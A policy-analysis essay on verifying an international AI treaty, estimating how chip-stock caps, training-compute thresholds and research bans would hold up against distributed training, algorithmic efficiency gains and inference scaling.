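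But missiles were an easier case. The sensor had to recognise only one type of missile, which required very little information. A forbidden training run may differ from a permitted one only in its size or its data, so the neutral data centre has to process a developer's most valuable secrets to produce a one-word answer. A flaw in its security could expose more than a team of human inspectors would see. Giving a neutral organisation control of the data centre would not remove this risk. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state may doubt such an organisation's impartiality or fear that its rival will infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

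In mid-2025 most of this system was still a design. Baker and colleagues listed unsolved problems, including how to show from network traffic that a cluster had run only the declared job. Harack and colleagues were more optimistic but still called for research into whether the chips' security features could withstand extremely sophisticated cyberattacks. They also said the cost and difficulty of the network devices were unknown.

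Even perfect equipment would reveal some information through the timing of its certificates. If it issued one after every large run, the dates would show how fast a laboratory was working. Issuing a single certificate every three months would hide those dates, but a forbidden twelve-day run on 1,000 H100s could then go undetected for as much as eleven weeks after it ended. Harack and colleagues list the length of this delay among what states would have to negotiate.

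## How large a training run a capped stock allows

A stock cap reveals less to the other side than a use limit does, so negotiators might hope that a cap alone could keep training runs small. A multiplication gives the largest run a state could complete under one:

*total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time*

The calculations below assume a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent and a utilisation of 40%. The H100's specified speed for 16-bit numbers is close to this, at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The utilisation is a little generous, since Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for two Chinese developers using H800s (H100s with slower links), and less for reinforcement learning.

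Together the assumptions give 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second. The earlier estimates used 10¹⁵, based on 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. The lower figure makes the cap look more effective, because it implies that a given stock of chips can do less computation.

Meta's Llama 3.1 allows a rough check of the formula. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) gives its training run as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 H100s, which would take about 67 days at the assumed speed. Meta's record of hardware failures covers 54 days of the run, so the formula is at least in the right range.

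### From chips to runs, and back

One million chips running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) could perform

*10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP*

This is about seven times Grok 4's training run and 50 times the estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, however, and may no longer hold the record. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the record has grown at that pace, it is now 4 or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a million chips would need a little over four months to match it. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it has. Growth has been uneven, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5.

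The same formula gives the largest stock that would keep every run below a chosen size. One chip performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year. To keep all one-year runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, a state could hold only about 7,900 chips. For the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, it could hold about 80, which would cost about $2 million at the H200's price.

Ordinary inference needs far more chips than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it split its computing about evenly between inference and research that year. That suggests it used roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference. The table compares several possible caps with this figure.

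| Cap (H100-equivalents) | Largest one-year run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Share of OpenAI's end-2025 inference it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | 0.01% |
| 7,900 | 10²⁶ | 1/5 | 0.9% |
| 40,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Equal | 5% |
| 870,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 22 times | All of it |
| 2 million (China's stock, end of 2025) | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 50 times | 2.3 times over |
| 14 million (US stock, end of 2025) | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 350 times | 16 times over |

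No cap in the table both prevents a training run the size of Grok 4's and leaves enough chips to serve one large company's customers. A cap of 40,000 chips would remove about 95% of OpenAI's inference capacity, even if OpenAI had all of them. A cap of 870,000 would preserve that capacity, but a government could stop using the chips to serve customers for 17 days and train another model the size of Grok 4.

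A cap could still rule out training runs far larger than today's. If the United States had frozen its chip stock at the end of 2025, it could not have completed a one-year run much larger than 350 times Grok 4's. If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach that limit around the beginning of 2029. Whether the limit would come soon enough to prevent a dangerous model depends on how much computation such a model needs, which nobody knows.

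### Changing the assumptions

None of the plausible changes to speed, utilisation or time rescues the cap.

| Assumptions | Largest stock that keeps runs below 10²⁶ FLOP | Below 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation, one year | 7,900 | 80 |
| Utilisation of 15% | 21,000 | 210 |
| Runs of at most nine months | 10,600 | 110 |
| 8-bit numbers, which double the speed | 4,000 | 40 |
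| Runs of up to two years | 4,000 | 40 |
| 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation and two years | 1,600 | 16 |

The last figure matches the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would set for an unmonitored site. Such a site would need two years to reach their upper threshold under the assumptions most favourable to the developer. The limit is for a single site, though, and would be absurdly low as a national cap.

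The length of a run deserves more attention than the other assumptions, because the treaty itself could change it. Today a developer has little reason to train one model for a whole year. A rival who waits, and then starts with better chips and algorithms, can finish first. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile at present rates of progress, with a range of 6 to 14 months. Rahman uses a version of the same model that also includes growing budgets:

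*longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)*

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending, each expressed as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At current growth factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the rates are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, and the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. (Epoch AI leaves out spending because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.)

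Rahman then supposes that a strict treaty slows growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for algorithms and 3% for spending. The longest worthwhile run becomes 740 days. These rates are guesses, based partly on correspondence with those who wrote the draft treaty, but an agreement that succeeds in slowing AI would clearly leave developers with less to gain by waiting for better equipment. They could train for longer, so a smaller stock would be enough for a run of any given size.

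### Chips at several sites

The formula assumes that all of a state's chips can work on one model, but they may not be in one place. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, so a run on a million chips would need at least two sites. Spreading the chips out could reduce their combined performance.

Splitting a training run between sites seems to lose little efficiency if dedicated fibre-optic cables connect them. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that a hypothetical network of 23 American sites, linked by 4,800 km of cable, could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation, which is 100 times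 the compute used to train Grok 4.

The sites exchange gradients after every batch of data, about every five seconds. If each exchange takes no more than a quarter of a second, it adds at most 5% to the training time. That requires connections with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

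Nobody has built such a network for a run of this size, and every extra link adds a point of failure. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer big single campuses as long as they can get the electricity. Under a stock cap, a government would prefer them too but could manage without them.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow to exchange gradients after every batch. Researchers have developed methods such as DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, reducing traffic up to 500-fold. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, was trained this way. Its contributors worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes synchronising.

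The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one copy to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as a single cluster to train an equally good model. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind version of the method that copes better with hardware failures.

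These runs have been small so far. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, the largest published DiLoCo-type run that Rahman found, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Rahman's simulation suggests that frontier-scale runs would be feasible over ordinary connections, but it extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model to as many as 250 times that number.

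This uncertainty has a limited effect on how safe a stock cap is. If a state scattered a million chips over 10,000 sites and suffered the full sixfold loss, in 100 days it could still train a model as good as one trained in a single cluster with about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train Grok 4. Scattering would have to cause a loss many times larger to make a cap of that size safe.

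### Pooled allowances and rented chips

States that each comply with a cap could still pool their chips for a larger training run. If 20 allies each held 7,900 chips, none could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP on its own in a year. Together, with good network connections, they could perform 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, four times the compute used to train Grok 4, and each could keep a copy of the model. To keep their joint runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, the treaty would have to allow each of them fewer than 400 chips.

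Negotiators could instead forbid joint training runs, or forbid a state to use more than a tenth of its stock for any one run. Either rule would limit how chips are used, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing. That would require the logs, sensors and network checks that the cap was supposed to avoid.

Renting raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI notes that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic and xAI are both American, so the deal would not change a national count. But if a company from a state at its cap rented a site of that size abroad, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten days without raising its own country's chip count.

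A treaty could count rented chips as belonging to the user's country, as the US licensing rule of November 2026 in effect does for Chinese companies, but inspectors would then have to track customers as well as chips.

### What a cap does limit

A stock cap limits the total computation a state can do in a year, whatever the size of the individual runs. A million chips can do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, enough for 25 training runs the size of Grok 4's or 600 the size of GPT-4's. Without a cap, these numbers grow quickly. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month.

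Developers would not use the whole allowance on finished models. According to Denain and Wu, final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest included spending on small-scale experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

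If a state with a million chips used half of them for inference and spent a tenth of the remaining computation on final runs, it would have about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year for those runs, slightly more than it would need to train Grok 4. If it instead spent the same share on final runs as MiniMax, it could do almost three runs of that size. These figures are rough because Denain and Wu measured spending rather than operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

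A government that wanted one enormous model could change this division by stopping most experiments and inference for a few months and using every chip for a single run. The run would be more likely to go wrong, since experiments show which methods work at large scale, but the government could reduce that risk by copying methods that others had already tested. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier use less compute for experiments by copying in this way, and found the evidence inconclusive.

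A cap would therefore restrict a broad research programme more reliably than a single large run. With half as many chips, researchers can do only about half as many experiments of a given size, and would probably find better algorithms more slowly. A training threshold doesn't cover this work if each experiment falls below it. An inspector who looks only at the size of the final run can also miss growth in research. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, even as its final run for GPT-5 shrank.

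## How efficiency gains weaken a fixed limit

A stock cap limits how much computation a state can do, but not how capable a model it can train with it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, so the largest training run the cap allows would produce a more capable model every year, much as warheads multiplied under SALT I's cap on launchers.

### Where the gains come from

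The most obvious efficiency gain comes from faster chips. A cap on the number of chips doesn't account for this gain, but a cap measured in H100-equivalents does, except for improvements in memory and networking.

Engineers can also raise utilisation, for example by moving data between chips more efficiently. Units based on a chip's specified speed don't reflect this. But utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a state that starts at 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5.

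Gains from better algorithms and training data have no known ceiling. The best-known algorithmic improvement is the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the recent gains may come from better data, as developers replace raw web pages with carefully filtered text and with synthetic data, which other models generate.

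Developers can also improve a finished model for a small fraction of its training cost, for example by teaching it to reason step by step. Epoch AI cites estimates that one such method usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. If a state trained a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under Scher and colleagues' upper threshold, and then added a method equivalent to ten times more training computation, the model would perform like one trained with nine times the threshold.

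Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, raises a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% of the computation. A threshold that counts only the small model's training leaves out the computation used to train the large one.

| Source of gain | Cap on the number of chips | Cap in H100-equivalents | Training threshold |
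|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | Misses it | Mostly counts it | Counts it |
| Higher utilisation | Misses it | Misses it | Counts it, if inspectors measure the operations performed |
| Better algorithms and data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Cheap improvements to a finished model | Misses it | Misses it | Mostly misses it |

A training threshold does best here, but none of the three limits accounts for better algorithms and data, where progress is fastest.

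### How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

Researchers usually measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less training computation developers need each year to reach the same capability. The standard reference, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used data on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the requirement halved every 7.8 months, a gain of about 3x a year. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months, or about 250x to 1.6x a year, so the familiar 3x figure is imprecise. The estimate covers only pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text.

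Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had newer models and a better yardstick. Any single test soon becomes too easy to tell good models apart, so they combined 38 tests into one capability score for 179 models. They then assumed that

*capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b*

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation includes several sizes built by the same method. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

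The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models. Two of the Llama generations imply gains of 4x and 5x a year, but the third implies 20x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the 20x figure but found no good reason to leave it out. Once they also allow for statistical error, their range is 1x (no progress) to 50x a year.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the smallest amount of computation used to reach each of a range of scores on a widely used index of AI capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate is 16x a year, and a weighted average is almost 60x.

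Each trend is based on a few models, and the individual rates range from 2x to 30,000x. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that this spread shows the method is unreliable, but agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress. The post's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures catch-up progress, which is how much less compute developers need to reproduce a capability that somebody has already reached. These developers know the capability is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's output, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. The newer models in MIRI's data also had more reasoning training, and some developers may have tuned them to do well on the tests.

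The catch-up rate shows how soon a state could rebuild a known dangerous model while staying within a treaty's limit. If the agreement came before anyone had built such a model, the slower rate at the frontier would matter more, because developers would have nothing to copy.

Newer estimates still vary widely. In 2026 Epoch AI's best guess was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four measurements to estimate about 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Tadepalli's paper is mainly about how efficiently a finished model runs. Its estimate rests mainly on the finding that the inference needed for a given score on a graduate-level science test fell by about 3.2x a year.

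### What compounding does to a cap

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years

*effective stock = actual stock × gᵗ*

To keep the best possible model at the same level, negotiators would have to divide the cap by the same factor. For example, a cap of 7,900 H100-equivalents keeps one-year runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, and the table shows what would happen to that cap after three years.

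| Gain per year | A fixed stock does the work of | The cap of 7,900 would have to fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 3.4 times as many chips | 2,300 |
| 3x | 27 times | 290 |
| 6x | 216 times | 37 |
| 10x | 1,000 times | 8 |
| 20x | 8,000 times | 1 |

Each of the five rates falls within at least two of the published ranges, so nobody can say whether the right cap in three years would be one chip or a few thousand.

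Efficiency gains also magnify the effect of counting errors. A 2% error in a stock of a million chips could leave 20,000 of them uncounted. If efficiency triples each year, those chips could do as much after three years as 540,000 could when the treaty began.

A fixed stock of chips would still slow progress. Ho and colleagues found that the capability score of the best models rose by 0.55 points a year, and estimated that better algorithms and data would have raised it by about 0.3 points a year even if training computation had stayed constant. By that measure, AI would keep advancing at a little over half its recent speed, and a jump as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, about 0.56 points, would take almost two years. The 0.3 estimate is very uncertain and could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5.

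### Whether a cap would slow the search for better algorithms

These calculations assume that efficiency would improve as fast under a cap as it does now. It might improve more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and an idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one. If the number of experiments researchers can run limits progress, a cap would slow efficiency gains and so remain effective for longer.

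*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental support for this view. The standard estimate implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the period's main innovations from small models, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Even counting innovations they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at that scale.

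Gundlach and colleagues think much of the rest of the efficiency gain depends on the size of the training run. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When they extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP, roughly the trend level of compute for notable models in 2023, they could explain a gain of about 3,400x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

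If that is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from running a few old inventions on ever more chips, and a cap would end those gains. Small hidden clusters would also benefit less than the headline rates suggest. However, no experiment used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion about 2023 depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out improvements to finished models.

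*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from data on existing models. It attributes frontier advances mainly to more computation, and finds that better methods matter most for fitting existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models. A treaty's cap would then slow progress at the frontier, but models that once needed a large cluster would keep getting easier to reproduce.

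However, many important inventions needed very little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation, in several cases because they were faster ways to calculate exactly the same result. All the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which a single H100 could now do in little more than a day.

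Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published. Failed attempts and later tests on large models would raise the totals, and closed companies may need more compute for their own discoveries. The requirements are also rising, and if the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. But researchers short of chips would choose their experiments more carefully.

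Barnett's limit of eight H100s applies to one research team, but a national cap of 7,900 would allow almost a thousand such teams. A cap of 870,000, enough to preserve OpenAI's inference at the end of 2025, would allow 870 projects of the size Barnett forecasts for 2028. The bottleneck argument therefore works best for caps so low that they would also shut down most ordinary AI services.

Economists have tried to measure the bottleneck by estimating how well research labour can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets opposite results from two versions of its model. Extra research labour makes up for a shortage of chips fairly easily in the basic version, but hardly helps in the version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Under a cap, though, frontier training runs would stop growing, so the experiments might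 not have to grow either.

The question becomes more urgent if AI systems do the research themselves. Tadepalli calculates when this would lead to a self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is roughly the situation a stock cap would create. In his model, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each chip both have to grow fast enough. The work per chip has to at least double each time cumulative research doubles. His central estimate is that it grows by a factor of 2.1, so the acceleration would only just sustain itself.

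Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. His model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so it can't be used to rebut the bottleneck argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of chips for either use among the things that could slow such a feedback loop, along with shortages of human labour and of chips to run AI researchers.

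Epoch AI expects the bottlenecks to be strong, but not strong enough to rule out an acceleration. It also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, perhaps because of better data, and improving data may depend less on large experiments.

A cap would probably slow efficiency gains but not stop them, so the limit would still weaken, only more slowly. Suppose the cap halved the rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale, from 3x a year to about 1.7x. A fixed stock of chips could then do about five times as much work after three years, and 27 times as much after six.

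### Lowering the limits over time

A treaty could offset these gains by requiring regular reductions in chip stocks. If efficiency improved 3x a year, each state would have to give up two-thirds of its chips every year. A state with 1 million chips would have to scrap or export about 667,000 in the first year, worth $18 billion at the H200's price. The remaining chips might still serve the same customers if inference became more efficient at a similar rate and demand did not grow.

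A fixed schedule for lowering the cap would depend on the rate of efficiency gains, which nobody knows. If the treaty assumed 3x per year and the true figure was 6x, the cap would be eight times too high after three years. If the true figure was 1.5x, the cap would be eight times too low, and states would have given up about a quarter of their original stock unnecessarily.

Negotiators could instead adjust the limits as evidence comes in. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to their training thresholds after the agreement takes effect. An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), also called for monitoring standards flexible enough to adapt as algorithms improve.

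But a treaty body would adjust the threshold after efficiency had already improved. The transformer delivered roughly two years of ordinary progress at once, and the body might not learn of the next such invention until someone had already used it to train a dangerous model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also finds that part of the efficiency gains belongs to individual companies. A government whose companies had a secret advantage would have little reason to tell other governments or to vote for a lower threshold.

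The limits would also become harder to enforce as they fell. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years, close to the level below which Scher and colleagues want to leave training unregulated. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored site would have to fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks limits on computing would probably become unworkable at some point, for example when one consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can erase knowledge of a published method.

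### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well as training. They admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that AI improves through both computation and algorithms, so progress would continue under a treaty that limited only one. Steady algorithmic gains would eventually force inspectors to monitor home computers. A sudden advance like the transformer could undermine the agreement with almost no warning, and an approach unlike today's might need so few chips that counting them would be pointless.

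The ban would cover research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as better distributed training. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblower programmes would encourage them to report violations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Developers could use only methods from an agreed list in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows with approval, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

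That last check is probably the most practical, because inspectors could look for new methods in code they already monitor. They would detect a new method used in a run above 10²² FLOP, but might miss its discovery. The experiments behind the transformer used about 250 times less computation than that in total. Eight H100s, enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, would also fit inside a site that the treaty leaves unmonitored. Researchers could therefore develop an innovation as important as the transformer without using a monitored data centre.

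The scope of the ban would also cause disputes. A faster method of calculation lets the same chips do more permitted inference, but it can also let them do more forbidden training. A government could defend almost any work on efficiency as an attempt to serve more customers with its capped stock of chips, and the cap would give it a strong reason to fund such work.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) agrees that chip controls alone can't stop progress, and cites DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that good algorithms can partly make up for limited hardware. But it notes that governments rarely monitor or steer research on algorithms, for political and practical reasons including the risk to innovation and a lack of capacity for oversight. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse the power to track researchers, but consider this less dangerous than leaving superintelligence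 in the hands of a few people. That argument will persuade only those who already expect superintelligence to arrive soon.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He co-wrote the draft treaty, so his view is not independent support. His estimate of a few months fits the high estimates of efficiency gains better than the low ones. If efficiency improves 20x a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by nearly two-thirds in four months. At 2.5x a year, the same drop takes more than a year.

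Barnett acknowledges that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a government that bars inspectors from its military data centres would probably bar them from its classified research too. A secret programme that recruited many of the best-known researchers might still attract attention, because they would disappear from public view. But if AI systems did the research, interviews with human researchers would reveal much less, and inspectors would have to find out what the permitted models were working on.

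## Why running models can matter as much as training them

A training threshold can prevent dangerous AI only if the danger comes from large training runs. For that to be true, a model's abilities must be more or less fixed once its training ends, and a model small enough to train legally must stay harmless no matter how many copies of it run. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) describes such thresholds as a way to regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of them.

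Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the EU AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP), a lapsed US executive order (10²⁶ FLOP) and Britain's emerging code all impose duties on training but none on inference. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict training but let people keep using current models. The aim is to stop progress before anyone builds a model that can automate AI research, but the limit on training would come too late if the permitted models can already do much of that research.

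### Training by running the model

After pre-training a model on text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful kind more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, states that each adjustment used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts and roughly 3 billion tokens. Over the whole process, the larger model's score on a software engineering test rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

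Making these attempts is inference. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the energy that went into Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, and describes making such attempts as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier measurements with new ones.

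| Case | Share spent on generating attempts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 87% | Energy for the reasoning model's own post-training |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 44%, plus 13% for grading | Cost of reinforcement learning |
| Three sets of earlier measurements | About 70%, 85% and over 90% | Time per training step |
| Gholipour and colleagues' tests | 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning | Time per training step |

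The shares measure different things, but in each case generating attempts was the largest single item.

Reinforcement learning also accounts for a growing share of total computation. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in early 2025, it took only 3.75% as much computation as pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). OpenAI then increased the computation used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between two generations of its reasoning models. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more computation after pre-training than during it. For a later model, Cursor says additional training and reinforcement learning made up 85% of the total computation.

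These are Cursor's claims about its own products, and the later model builds on an open model that Cursor did not have to pre-train. By contrast, post-training the 32B Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 9% as many chip-hours as training its base model. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of the training budget for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the total budget grew. Nobody has shown that this trend continues up to frontier scale.

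A treaty would have to say which of these operations count as training. If it counted only pre-training, it would miss more than half of the computation behind a model like Composer 1.5. If it also counted the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, inspectors would have to know which inference jobs had fed a training run. Their accounting would also be less precise, because chips run inefficiently during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of at most 20%. If actual utilisation were 20%, an inspector who assumed 50% would be unable to account for 60% of an honest operator's capacity.

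Slow links between groups of chips would still hinder this kind of training. The chips that generate attempts need the updated weights after each adjustment, which are as much data to send as a set of gradients.

### Models that write training data

Slow links would not help when one model writes the text on which another will train, because only the text has to leave the building. A pod of 128 chips that generates 100,000 tokens a second produces 8.6 billion a day. A hundred such pods, all honestly described as running inference, could write 30 trillion tokens in 35 days, as many as Xiaomi used to pre-train its larger model. (Developers would not want that much synthetic text from one source, but they could use the same capacity to write more and keep the best.)

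Running models already makes up a good part of developing them. Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating data for Olmo 3 emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than all the final training runs combined.

The two models can belong to different companies or countries. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models to train its own. That inference ran on Anthropic's chips for what looked like a customer. It would not have counted toward a cap on China's chips or a threshold on MiniMax's training run.

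Ord describes how a developer could repeat this process to improve a model step by step. The Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. Its designers had a model play 25,000 games against itself, using a search that looked many moves ahead. The search made the model much stronger but slower. They then trained the model to predict the stronger version's moves directly, so that it needed less searching to play as well, and repeated the cycle. With language models, long reasoning could take the place of the search. Ord thinks this might lead to explosive growth in capabilities, though it is harder for tasks whose answers nobody can check automatically. Inspectors applying a threshold would catch this kind of training only if they added up the compute used in every round, including the inference.

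### More computation per answer

A finished model can also do better by working on a problem for longer. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. Letting the models use 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill for this.

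Other tests show the same pattern. AISI reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. In one set of hacking tasks, the models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they had budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with training:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference*

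A model trained at Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 2.8), or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train Grok 4.

The rule probably overstates the gains when extrapolated that far. It comes from experiments with smaller changes, and Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau beyond which extra inference stops helping. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference. AISI found that each doubling of the inference budget adds only about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes more computation. It also warns that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones. Still, by this rule, even the hundredfold increase in inference that AISI has tried would be worth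 a 25-fold increase in training computation.

### Many copies of a permitted model

Chip owners must choose between running more copies of a model and giving each copy more computation. The table shows this tradeoff for 100,000 H100-equivalents running a model with 100 billion weights, using the earlier estimate of 170 million tokens per chip per day.

| Tokens per attempt | Attempts per day | FLOP per attempt |
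|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 million | 1.7 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 million | 170,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

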